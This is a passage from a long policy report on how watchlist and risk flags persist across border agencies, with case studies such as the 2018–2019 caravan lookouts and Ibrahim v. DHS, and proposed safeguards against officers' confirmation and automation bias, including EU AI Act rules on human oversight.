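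Officers can also come to treat a possible match as a confirmed one. The first officer sees that Marques's name resembles a listed person's and writes "possible watchlist match". The next officer reads this as a watchlist match, and a third describes her as previously watchlisted. Each rewording drops only a little of the uncertainty, but the last one is false. CBP keeps possible matches for as long as confirmed ones, so a record needs to show later readers clearly which kind it describes.

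Two databases can appear to confirm each other when one has copied the other or both rely on the same tip. CBP says that its officers may search different sources to make sure that "information in one system is corroborated by other systems", but this check works only if the systems collected the information independently.

In the courier example, an officer who finds the same flag in three databases and treats each as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 16 three times and gets 4,096 to 999. The traveller then appears to have about an 80% chance of being a courier instead of 1.6%, although the officer has learned nothing new since the first search.

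CBP says the newer interface of its targeting system combines possible matches from several sources and removes duplicate records. This should help when the same lookout appears twice. Duplication is much harder to recognise when one record is a lookout and the other is a visa refusal that the lookout helped to cause. The system would have to record where each conclusion came from to detect that.

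The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee explains that one person may have several records on the terrorist watchlist, because the government keeps sets of identifying details separate until it can confirm that they belong to the same individual. This avoids wrongly merging two people's records. But an officer who sees several entries might think that several agencies reported the traveller, when the entries may all come from one nomination.

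Corrections are the hardest information to pass between agencies. A change to a source record reaches the targeting system's copy quickly, but a consular officer's refusal or a booth officer's remark is a new record, and it stays the same when the information behind it changes. If investigators delete the lookout on Marques, her visa refusal will remain. The refusal may even look stronger, because nothing in the current records would show that it depended on a lookout.

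Responsibility for mistakes is also divided. CBP treats lookouts from other agencies as under its own control because its officers act on them, but it holds each agency responsible for the accuracy of the data it supplies. If a booth officer finds that a lookout is wrong, CBP has to settle the discrepancy with the agency that owns the information. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee also found disagreement about removing people from the watchlist. GAO had said that a presidential directive required agencies to send information for removing people who no longer had a link to terrorism, but the FBI told the staff that the directive contained no such requirement.

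A successful correction may solve only part of a traveller's problem. When the Threat Screening Center tells CBP that a traveller was mistaken for a listed person, CBP creates an override to prevent another referral for the same error. TSA, the airport security agency, keeps its own list of cleared travellers and adds people after hearing from the department's complaints programme, according to GAO. The Senate staff counted at least 22 reasons why TSA or CBP might give an American extra screening, and noted that resolving one may leave others in place. Neither agency collected the data needed to tell whether these overlapping checks kept stopping the same people.

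### The case for sharing

Separate databases are also dangerous, because an airline cannot stop a passenger over a warning that nobody has passed on. Before the government set up the screening centre in 2003, nine federal agencies kept 12 separate watchlists. At the time of the September 2001 attacks, the aviation authority's No Fly List had only 12 names, and the authority did not know that the State Department kept a list of known or suspected terrorists, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

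Sharing would not have been enough by itself. Some of the hijackers were selected for extra screening that day, but the rules required staff to search only their checked bags. The flag worked as designed but led to the wrong action. When an agency passes on a name, it also needs to explain what the recipient should look for.

In 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with explosives, although the government had enough information to put him on the watchlist. Officials then changed the listing procedures, and both nominations and records increased. Agencies face stronger pressure to add and share flags than to remove them, because a missed attacker leads to a public inquiry, while a harmless traveller held for two hours in secondary inspection rarely attracts public attention.

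The Senate staff noted that no terrorist had brought down an American aircraft since the government expanded its screening after 2001. Shared watchlists may have contributed, but cockpit doors, bag checks and intelligence work changed too, so that record cannot show how much the lists helped. It also does not show that every recipient needs every flag.

Sharing can also help innocent people. If the officer who inspected Marques four years ago had kept the result in a local notebook, a new officer could not have learned that she passed. A shared record can count in her favour if it includes the reason for the referral and the result, so agencies can sometimes make fairer decisions by sharing more.

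Secrecy limits what agencies can pass on with a flag. GAO reports the government's view that telling people they are listed could expose its sources and let suspects destroy evidence. Sending the full intelligence to every booth or patrol car would create a similar risk. But an agency could often send a rough indication of how strong the evidence is, the date of the information and the result of the last check without identifying the source. ETIAS is supposed to give border guards the reason for a flag and remove it after one check, which suggests that officials can design shared warnings to expire.

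## Investigations and court cases of flags that outlasted their basis

Outsiders can rarely trace a flag from entry to removal. The few exceptions come mostly from inspectors with access to agency emails and from travellers who sued. In nearly all of these cases, a person, not an algorithm, flagged the traveller by typing in a lookout or filling in a form. The cases are still relevant to algorithmic flags because, with either kind, the officer sees a label on a screen and little or nothing about the reason for it. In Howard's face-matching experiment, labels influenced volunteers equally whether they thought a person or a computer had produced them.

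### Lookouts on Americans linked to the migrant caravan

In late 2018, thousands of Central Americans travelled through Mexico towards the US border in what became known as the migrant caravan. According to Sands's CNN report, *Trump-era CBP targeted US citizens, including journalists and lawyers, amid caravan concerns*, CBP's response, Operation Secure Line, included a section that gathered intelligence on possible organisers. Early in 2019, journalists, lawyers and supporters of the migrants complained that CBP was harassing them. DHS's internal watchdog, the inspector general, investigated and reported in September 2021.

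Inspectors identified 51 lookouts on Americans, but CBP's records were incomplete, so there may have been others. Officers sent 39 of these people to secondary inspection (The Washington Times, 2021). Members of a counterterrorism unit questioned all 39, according to ProPublica's *A secretive counterterrorism team interrogated dozens of citizens at the border*, and some inspections lasted several hours.

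CBP's policy, in place since 1990, allowed officials to enter a lookout on a citizen only if they suspected that person of a crime. For 25 of the 51 people, inspectors found no evidence of direct involvement in anything illegal, only a connection with someone else under suspicion. An official entered lookouts on two lawyers because they had once crossed the border with a person thought to run a WhatsApp group for the caravan. Another American had crossed with someone whom officials did not identify as a possible organiser until months later.

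Many of the officials did not know the policy or had not been trained in it. At least two senior officials told inspectors that officers could stop people for "virtually any reason". An official might therefore record a suspicion of smuggling in one lookout and only a shared car journey in another, but both led to the same referral.

Officials also left lookouts in place that had served their purpose. CBP had entered most of them to gather information, so a single interview would often have been enough. Because officials did not remove them promptly, some people were inspected repeatedly and unnecessarily, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP Targeted Americans Associated with the 2018–2019 Migrant Caravan*, a summary of the review. These travellers had given officers no new reason for suspicion.

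The inspectors found "no direct evidence" in emails or interviews that officials had entered the lookouts to retaliate against, harass or intimidate anyone. CBP welcomed their conclusion that it had legitimate reasons for the lookouts, and called lookouts integral to its mission. It said its wider response was essential because of the risk of mass irregular migration and of violence against its officers. Some caravan members had thrown rocks at CBP staff on 1 January 2019. CBP accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations and agreed to train staff to create lookouts only for law enforcement purposes. But ProPublica noted that CBP did not promise to question only people who were themselves suspected of crimes.

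The inspectors were most concerned about five journalists. One official entered lookouts on all five, supposedly to learn what they knew about an illegal crossing. Officers sent all five to secondary inspection when they returned but asked none of them about the crossing. The inspectors did not believe the official's explanation. If it was false, the lookouts were a pretext, not a product of confirmation bias. Alternatively, the officers who questioned the journalists may never have learned the stated reason. In either case, they acted on the lookouts without checking the grounds for them.

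CBP also shared its suspicions with Mexico. In December 2018, a CBP official asked the country to refuse entry to a group that included 14 Americans. CBP could not give the inspectors a genuine basis for the request and later admitted that the reasons it had given Mexico were untrue. A Mexican officer who received the names had no way to know that the reasons were false.

### How two lookouts cost two travellers their memberships

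A companion report from the DHS Office of Inspector General, *Trusted Traveler Revocations for Americans Associated with the 2018-2019 Migrant Caravan* (2022), describes a shorter chain of events in more detail. CBP revoked three Americans' memberships in trusted-traveller programmes such as Global Entry, which speed up border crossings for people CBP has vetted in advance. All three were linked to the caravan, and two of the revocations were based on lookouts that nobody had properly checked.

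The chain began at CBP's National Targeting Center, where analysts were researching people named in field reports about the caravan. Five of those people were trusted travellers, and the analysts found what they considered derogatory information about two of them, both women. The analysts did not know whether this information disqualified a member. One official asked the office that vets members what kind of information would, and got no reply.

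The analysts entered lookouts on both women anyway, and supervisors approved them. For one woman, the analysts had found connections over several years that they thought troubling, but they had not looked for innocent explanations. When the inspectors searched the internet, they found public information suggesting that the connections might come from advocacy work. It had been online when the analysts did their research. For the other woman, the analysts reached their conclusion despite information that pointed the other way. (The published report blacks out the details.)

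The vetting office then confirmed that the two women were the people named in the lookouts and revoked their memberships. CBP's policy was to revoke on a positive match with a TECS record, so the office's staff did not examine the information behind the record. The analysts told inspectors they had not known that the vetting office would accept their work without question.

Neither office, therefore, ever decided that the information was good enough to justify revoking a membership. The analysts had doubts and tried to raise the question, but after the transfer the vetting office treated the existence of a lookout as the answer.

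The third traveller kept his membership at first. A CBP intelligence unit in San Diego was interested in him and in one of the two women, although it had not established that either was present when caravan members tried to storm the border. Officers took both travellers' membership cards and told them to arrange interviews. The vetting office revoked the woman's membership before she could do so. The official who interviewed the man some months later decided that he was still eligible, returned his card and recorded why.

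CBP later revoked his membership too, without interviewing him again, after receiving further information that it considered high-risk. His first interview shows only that an official could reject a suspicion after asking about it. The two women had no chance to answer such questions before CBP revoked their memberships. One later asked for reconsideration, and CBP's ombudsman upheld the revocation.

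CBP disputed the finding that it had not evaluated the information. It cited vetting procedures, but these dated from August 2021, long after the revocations. It also said it had since reviewed both cases and found the decisions sound. The inspectors asked for evidence that this review had considered the public information about advocacy work. They also said vetting staff should not assume that the information in a lookout was accurate, because CBP allowed officials to enter unsubstantiated information.

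The vetting office applied no threshold to the evidence when it revoked memberships. A low threshold would be defensible, because membership is a privilege and losing access to a faster lane is a small harm compared with detention. Under CBP's handbook, the agency should generally deny an application if it cannot establish that the person is low-risk.

The analysts' failure to look for innocent explanations is consistent with confirmation bias, though they may have expected the next office to do it. The vetting staff's behaviour is easier to classify because they were following instructions when they deferred to the lookouts, whatever they believed about the two women.

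### Ibrahim and the wrongly completed form

The fullest record of a persistent flag comes from the trial in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, sued the US government in 2006. Judge Alsup (2014) set out what had happened to her entries on the government's lists over nearly a decade.

In November 2004, an FBI agent filled in a form to nominate Rahinah Ibrahim for several watchlists. The form asked him to mark the lists on which she should *not* appear, but he marked the ones on which he wanted her. As a result, he put her on the No Fly List by mistake.

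On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter. She had asked for a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. The airline found her on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then told her they had taken her off the list, and she flew the next day. But the correction covered only the No Fly List, and more changes followed.

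| Date | Change | Reason in the trial record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Off the No Fly List, but still on the main watchlist, the list for extra airport screening and the visa officers' list | She did not belong on the No Fly List |
| December 2005 | Off the extra-screening list, and at about that time added to lists used by Australia and Canada | None |
| September 2006 | Off the main watchlist | She did not meet the standard of reasonable suspicion |
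| March 2007 | Back on the main watchlist | None |
| May 2007 | Off again | None |
| October 2009 | Back on, with her details sent only to visa and border databases | A secret exception to the usual standard |

The day after Ibrahim's arrest, an official in the State Department's visa office wrote an email about a stack of visas awaiting revocation, including hers. The official complained that the files held "virtually no derogatory information" and that the only way to learn more was to phone each FBI agent, who might never call back. There was no time for that, so the office would accept the opening of an investigation as a sufficient sign that the person might be ineligible. It revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January.

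A week later, another official in the same office explained the decision to the US embassy in Malaysia. The official wrote that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", when she applied for a new visa. The official guessed that she would probably qualify for one.

These emails are unusually good evidence of deference. The first official knew the files contained almost nothing, and the second thought Ibrahim was probably harmless. The office acted on the flag even though it hadn't changed what these officials believed about her. The State Department then entered a new record warning visa officers that she might be inadmissible, so the first flag led to a second, although nobody in the office had seen the reason for the first.

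The wrongly completed form may not account for everything that happened to Ibrahim. The agent had intended to put her on the visa officers' list, so she might have lost her visa even if he had marked the right boxes. Alsup also read the classified information behind later visa refusals in 2009 and 2013. It was different from the 2004 nomination and, if accurate, justified the refusals. He found that Ibrahim reasonably suspected a link between the mistake and her later troubles, "whether true or not".

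The government conceded at trial that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security. The agent had learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it. Alsup compared mistaken information of this kind to "a bad credit report that will never go away", because correcting the main watchlist did not automatically correct the copies that other agencies held.

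He held that due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, entitled her to a full correction. The government had to search all its lists and databases, remove or correct every trace of the mistaken entries, and swear that it had done so. It also had to tell her that she was no longer on the No Fly List, but the order did not give her a visa.

The trial produced another example. Ibrahim's elder daughter, an American citizen born in Seattle, was due to fly in from Malaysia as a witness. CBP's targeting centre matched her to a watchlist record meant for judging whether foreigners may enter the United States, a test that does not apply to citizens. Within six minutes CBP saw that she appeared to be American, but it still wanted someone to verify her identity at check-in. It asked the airline to call when she arrived, in an email whose subject line began "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST".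 She could not board her flight. The government corrected her record the next day.

### What other listed travellers could prove in court

Ibrahim won because the government had made a mistake it could not deny. Travellers who challenge the watchlist as a whole have had less success. In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 people who believed they were on it argued that the government gave them no fair way to contest their listing. The trial court agreed, partly because it found that the list deterred them from travelling, according to SC Lawyers Weekly's *Constitutional* (2021).

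The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* (2021). Judge Wilkinson, quoted by the legal journalist Jerry Lambe, wrote that the plaintiffs had no protected liberty interest "in being free from screening and delays at the border". The delays they described ran from a few minutes to 12 hours, and most were towards the shorter end. The court also rejected their claim of damage to their reputations, because the government does not publish the names. It did not rule out that a particular officer's treatment of a particular traveller could be unlawful.

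One plaintiff, Anas Elhady, said that officers handcuffed him and questioned him for hours in a room so cold that he passed out. But most of the plaintiffs had also crossed the border without trouble a fair part of the time. If they were on the watchlist throughout, officers must have responded to the same flag in very different ways. CBP had no formal policy of sending everyone on the watchlist to secondary inspection, though the court thought it common sense that officers would choose them more often.

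The judgment also says that the screening centre received about 113,000 nominations a year and accepted around 99% of them. Agencies may nominate carefully, but with a rate this high, the centre's acceptance adds little to the nominating agency's opinion. This matters to any officer who assumes that a listed person has passed a demanding test.

Removal from a list may not end a court case. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents told him in 2009 that he was on the No Fly List, questioned him about his mosque in Oregon and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He refused and later sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

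In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the government had not made Yonas Fikre's lawsuit moot by removing him from the No Fly List. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it currently held, but that did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, such as attending a mosque. It therefore had not shown that its challenged conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, and it called its ruling provisional because nobody had yet tested Fikre's allegations.

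A 2025 case applied that ruling to Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran who drives lorries in Oklahoma. He came off the No Fly List in 2020 but, according to his lawsuit, stayed on the wider watchlist. He alleged that Oklahoma City police stopped him five times between November 2022 and January 2023 because of it. The police department then agreed not to stop anyone solely because of a watchlist entry. In May 2025, TSA provisionally refused him two credentials relevant to his work.

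In *Long v. Bondi*, the appeal judges considered whether TSA had relied on the flag or on the evidence behind it. Government lawyers said that TSA consulted the watchlist only to find the underlying information, and that being listed did not decide an application. Judge Rushing (2025) answered that if Long had not been listed, the search would have found nothing to follow up. TSA also learned from the listing that another agency reasonably suspected him of links to terrorism. She found it plausible that TSA had relied on that at least in part, and the court sent his claims back to the trial court.

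The appeal court decided only that Long could continue his case, not whether his listing had a basis. The government had told him it was concerned about training he had taken part in and about his 2015 arrest near the Syrian border.

### European travellers who could not see their records

In its investigation with the magazine *Wired*, Lighthouse Reports described false flight records for Frank van der Linde, an activist from the Netherlands. The records show how wrong data can reach a risk-scoring system, but not that an officer ever stopped him because of them. His dispute with the police is better evidence of a flag that persisted.

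In 2019, van der Linde discovered that Dutch police had put him on a terrorism watchlist and sent his profile to Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Surveillance and hidden data sharing by Europol*. The fund pays for his litigation, so this is largely his side's account. Europol refused to show him the file. In 2022, the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol to grant him access and found that Europol had tried to delete the data to avoid doing so. The supervisor then suspended the order while a Dutch court considered the same data.

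Van der Linde and his supporters say that Europol justified its refusal by citing the Dutch police's objections, and that the Dutch police later cited Europol's. In 2024, a court in Amsterdam appointed an independent expert to check whether the police still held anything on him. Van der Linde asked Europol for compensation in June 2025. Deleting his data would also have removed the evidence of what the police had shared, although a wrongly flagged person normally wants deletion.

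Sakir Khader, a Dutch-Palestinian photographer and film-maker, has had similar difficulty tracing a flag across borders. He says he faces serious obstacles when travelling for work in the Middle East, and the investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that he is on the American watchlist. He suspects that Dutch authorities wrongly supplied his details. In March 2026, a court in Haarlem ordered the foreign minister and the national police chief to reconsider his request for his data and give better reasons for anything they withheld, according to NL Times' *Dutch court orders review of data access denial in case of journalist* (2026). The court did not find that he had been listed by mistake.

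A traveller's difficulties may continue even after a flag expires on time. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 154* describes a man whom Poland listed in a national register of undesirable foreigners in 2016 and banned from entering the Schengen area until 2021. He complained that nobody had told him why he was considered a threat. After the ban expired he returned on a valid visa, but he could not get a work and residence permit before he died in 2024. He blamed his listing in the records, although Poland had already refused him permanent residence the year before the ban.

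### Why persistence is easier to prove than bias

Databases often record when someone enters, changes or deletes a flag, so an investigator can often prove that a flag outlasted its purpose without knowing what anyone thought. But these records can have gaps. CBP did not fully document the caravan lookouts, and Ibrahim's trial did not establish whether every agency deleted her details when they were deleted from the main watchlist.

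These cases do not show how common such failures are. Inspectors chose the caravan cases because of complaints in the press, and they examined only three revocations. A law professor who testified for Ibrahim warned on Just Security that courts would face harder questions in later cases, because the mistake in Ibrahim's was so blatant. An agent in that case admitted marking the wrong boxes, and a traveller flagged because of an exaggerated rumour is much less likely to get such an admission. Most of what Elhady, Fikre and Long alleged has never been tested at trial.

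Confirmation bias is even harder to find in a file. For the trusted-traveller report, inspectors collected more than 115,000 emails from 15 people and interviewed CBP employees 30 times. They were looking for signs of retaliation, a motive that somebody might mention to a colleague, whereas an officer's misreading of a traveller's answer would leave no such evidence.

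## Safeguards at the moment of decision

An officer who misreads a traveller's hesitation leaves little evidence for an inspector to find later, so the best time to prevent the mistake, or at least record it, is while the traveller is still at the desk. Psychologists and lawmakers have proposed several ways to do this, most of which take extra time or let some offenders through.

### Judging first and seeing the flag second

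Sequential unmasking requires examiners to record a judgement on the raw evidence before they see information that might bias it. The idea comes from forensic science. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the version they recommend, examiners never see information irrelevant to the decision. They see relevant but potentially biasing information late and in the smallest amount possible, and it is recorded in the file.

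An officer scanning Ana Marques's passport would at first see only her photograph and travel details. The officer would compare her face with the photograph, ask why she had come and enter a quick rating, such as "no concern" or "doubtful". The system would lock this rating and then show the flag. The officer could ask more questions and enter a second rating, and the system would keep both. A warning that a traveller may be armed would still have to appear at once. In CBP's newer arrival process, by contrast, officers receive alerts before passengers reach them.

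Delaying the flag keeps it from affecting the officer's opening questions and first reading of the answers. It also keeps Marques from becoming defensive because the officer already suspects her. Officers may still defer to the flag once they see it. Hua's face-matching volunteers answered before they saw the system's verdict, but still changed correct answers to match its wrong ones. Comparing the two ratings would show when officers defer. If officers rated 1,000 flagged travellers "no concern" and then referred 900 of them without asking anything more, the agency would know that the flag had caused the referrals.

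Stewart and Kukucka recommend this procedure but did not test it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's suggestion if they had to make a preliminary decision first. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's game-show experiment, flags moved viewers' estimates about three times as far when they came before the clip as when they came after it, which suggests how large the effect of timing might be.

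Delaying reliable flags can also make judgments less accurate. Most flags in the same experiment were right, and viewers judged the clips flagged as likely steals less accurately when they saw the flag late. The courier rule, however, is wrong about more than 98% of the people it flags, so an officer who is slow to believe it will usually be right.

Entering a first rating also takes time. If it took ten seconds for each of the 59 million non-British arrivals in Britain in a year, the total would be about 164,000 hours, or the working time of roughly 100 officers. Using the procedure only in secondary inspection would take far less time, but an officer there already knows that the traveller was sent in for a reason.

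Safeguards for face searches take little extra time. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the software's scores and the candidates' histories, shuffling the order, showing one face at a time, and telling the examiner that the right person may not be on the list. They also suggest adding "fillers", faces of people who could not be the person sought, such as someone who had already died. In their experiment, 74% of volunteers picked a man from the list with scores, and all of them were wrong. If three equally similar fillers had been added to the three candidates, about half of those mistakes would have been picks of fillers, which an agency would know were wrong. An agency could use this method to measure its officers' error rate without knowing whether any real candidate was the person sought.

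### Reasons and error rates on the screen

A bare label such as "match" leaves the officer to guess how strong the evidence is. An agency could instead show the reason for the flag, its date and how often such flags are wrong. These details are meant to keep the officer from giving the flag too much weight or treating an old flag as new evidence.

According to Green, studies have found that explanations do not help people use algorithmic predictions and can make them trust wrong ones more. In one study, explanations had this effect even when they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. In Selten's experiment, explanations did not make Dutch police trust the advice more.

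An explanation could even make confirmation bias worse by giving the officer a story to confirm. If the screen shows that Marques booked late and paid in cash, the officer will probably ask about the booking and may never ask about the trade fair. It would be safer to show the explanation after the first rating and include a check that could clear her, such as looking up the exhibitors.

Error rates are simpler, but an agency has to choose the right one. The courier rule classifies 95% of all travellers correctly, because nearly all of them are harmless and it flags few of those. An officer who read "95% accurate" beside Marques's name would probably conclude that she was a courier. "About 16 in 1,000 people with this flag are couriers" describes the same rule and is much harder to misread. Barragan, Kokje and Loconte all gave their participants an overall accuracy figure, so their mixed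 results are weak evidence of how officers would respond to the share of flagged people who are couriers.

European agencies already have a useful figure on false positives. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, five in six people flagged by automated checks of airline booking records were false positives. This figure can include only the wrong matches that somebody caught.

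Accurate figures may also lead officers to ignore flags. If officers who read "16 in 1,000" questioned only half of the flagged travellers properly, they would miss about half of the couriers the rule could have helped them catch. The agency would have to explain that a flag can justify five minutes of questions and still be far too weak to justify a refusal.

### A second officer who does not know of the flag

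In a blind second review, another officer judges the case without knowing about the flag or the first officer's opinion. This is meant to stop the bias snowball, in which each officer treats the previous officer's remark as evidence. Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind review for every judgement on a face search. In American secondary inspection, however, the booth officer's remarks appear on the second officer's screen from the start.

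An agency could change this without rebuilding the system. The secondary officer would receive an instruction such as "establish the purpose of the trip", then interview Marques and record a view before opening the booth officer's remarks.

A new interview is better than a recording of the old one, because the first officer's suspicion may already have made Marques defensive, as it did the suspects in Kassin's experiment.

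Suppose each of two officers wrongly refuses 10% of genuine visitors and correctly refuses 80% of people who do not qualify. If their errors are independent and a refusal requires both to agree, wrongful refusals fall to 1%, but correct refusals fall to 64%. The agency would wrongly refuse nine fewer of every 100 genuine visitors, but admit 16 more of every 100 unqualified people. Because genuine visitors are far more numerous, that trade-off may be worthwhile when screening tourists, but it would be a poor one when screening suspected bombers. The agency could also have a supervisor settle disagreements instead of treating each one as a clearance.

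Blind review would need few staff if agencies saved it for serious decisions. At half an hour each, reviewing Britain's roughly 18,300 refusals of entry in 2025 would take about 9,200 hours, or the work of about six officers. The practical difficulty is keeping reviewers from knowing why they received a case, since a reviewer who sees only proposed refusals will soon guess the reason.

### Written reasons for following a flag as well as rejecting it

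Agencies often ask officers to justify only the decisions that go against the computer, and Croydon's visa managers mainly checked decisions of that kind. A busy officer can therefore save work by agreeing with the flag. Green writes that researchers still need to evaluate measures such as requiring written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides.

Requiring a reason either way would remove the shortcut. An officer referring Marques would write what she said or did that supported the referral, or state that the flag was the only reason. "Flag only" should be an acceptable answer, because officers who think it will get them into trouble will write "evasive" instead and mislead the next reader.

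Officers can explain a decision sincerely and still leave out the flag, as Taylor's police officers left out the dispatcher's warning. The same problem arises in a case Green discusses, in which Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a prison sentence partly because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without seeing a risk score. Nobody can verify that claim once the judge has seen the score. If the judge had first recorded a provisional sentence, anyone could have compared it with the final one.

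Officers under pressure also tend to copy standard wording, as some British visa staff did. A short form would be harder to fill with empty phrases if it asked for one fact against the traveller and one in her favour. Having to name a favourable fact would push the officer to look for one, which confirmation bias makes less likely. The form might add a minute to each referral, and some officers would probably refer fewer people to avoid it.

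### Travellers chosen by lot

If everyone in secondary inspection was sent there on suspicion, an officer can treat a traveller's presence as evidence. Mixing in unflagged travellers weakens that inference, provided the officer cannot tell who they are. A computer would have to choose them, and the screen would have to hide every traveller's reason for referral until the officer had recorded an initial judgement. CBP already refers some people at random, but the secondary officer sees the reason for the referral.

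The randomly chosen travellers also act as a control group, like fillers in a face search. If officers rated 30% of them and 32% of the flagged travellers "doubtful", the ratings would barely distinguish the two groups. The agency would also learn from them how often its rules miss someone.

This safeguard leads to the most missed cases. Suppose a secondary area can question 100 people a day and catches 70% of the couriers it sees. If the courier rule selects all 100, officers find about 1.1 couriers a day. If a lottery selects 20 of them instead, officers find about 0.9, nearly a fifth fewer, because unflagged travellers are so rarely couriers. With only five lottery places, the loss is under 5%, but the agency learns more slowly and officers will still assume that nearly everyone in the room is a suspect. The lottery also delays travellers for an inspection that nothing about them justified.

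### Training and warnings

Agencies can add a warning to the screen or a lesson to a training course without slowing the queue or changing how the system works. The warning is meant to make officers check a flag before they act on it.

Training and instructions have shown only a small measured benefit. Wrong labels still misled students in Fysh and Bindemann's study when they were trying to ignore them. Green cites reviews showing that automation bias persists after training and after instructions to verify the system's output, although training can reduce some forms of it. Stewart and Kukucka report that teaching people to compare faces has brought small and inconsistent gains.

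Many users of face recognition have had no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the GAO, the congressional audit office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used it had completed formal training. Untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Training them is sensible, but on this evidence it would add to their knowledge without making them much less likely to be misled.

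### The legal duty of human review

European law relies heavily on human review, and its main rule on bias is close to a warning. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, people must be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while those systems are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.

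An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still be affected by it, as the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study were. The duties to explain limits and support correct interpretation could be more effective if regulators read them as requiring the screen to show error rates. The article does not require a provider to hide a flag until the officer has made a first judgement, and it does not mention confirmation bias.

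Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a listed person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. "Separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate. An exempt border agency still has to meet the article's other requirements.

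None of this binds border systems yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the postponed rules cover biometrics and migration. Article 111 separately gives the EU's own large databases more time to comply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list of these databases, which includes the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS.

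| High-risk AI system | Date for meeting Article 14 |
|---|---|
| New border or biometric system | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authority's system already in use by then, with no significant design change afterwards | 2 August 2030 |
| AI component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Agencies probably cannot avoid the rules by pointing out that an officer makes the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to Legal 500. Amendments have also softened the duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their employees' knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

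A stricter duty already applies to airline booking records. In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the law under which national units screen these records. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly. It held that, because the automated checks produced so many false positives, the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows.

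A member of the unit's staff must review every match individually. The unit must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether the person may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and it must document each review. If the reviewer finds no reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the match on. If the reviewer's result differs from the automated one, the authority that receives the case must give preference to the reviewer's.

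The Court of Justice of the European Union also required the screening criteria to take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. This requirement comes closest to addressing confirmation bias, because it makes considering innocent explanations part of the procedure instead of relying on an officer to think of them. The judges ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review, reasoning that a reviewer cannot check a flag if nobody can tell why the program flagged the passenger.

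But the reviewer still starts from the match. Suppose a unit reviews 600 matches, 500 of them false, and passes on all 100 correct matches and one in ten of the false ones. A third of the cases it sends to the police are then wrong, but each has been endorsed by a human reviewer, whose conclusion the police must prefer to the computer's result. The judges also did not say how many false positives would make a screening system disproportionate (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

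### Whether human review works

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms usually fail and can do harm. He examined 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. An agency can easily satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions just by having somebody approve each result.

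Green's main objection is that people are bad at checking algorithms. London police who used live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Green also sees a contradiction in asking people to check a system that an agency bought because it predicts better than they do, since judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

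Green also argues that the promise of human review makes a poor tool acceptable and then shifts blame away from the tool when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigators. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks officials should improve or stop using any tool they would not trust without frequent overrides.

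The best counterexamples include Allegheny County's call screeners, the West Point cadets and Edakoth's face-matching volunteers, who did catch errors. But the screeners often missed scores that were too high, and the volunteers also rejected many true matches. Green mentions the Allegheny result and contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the people who caught errors had evidence or skill that did not depend on the algorithm. Green's contradiction is strongest for face matching, where the software is usually more accurate than the officer. It is weaker for a courier rule. Such a rule may predict better than any officer and still be wrong about 98% of the people it flags, but an officer who opens a suitcase gets information that the rule could not have used.

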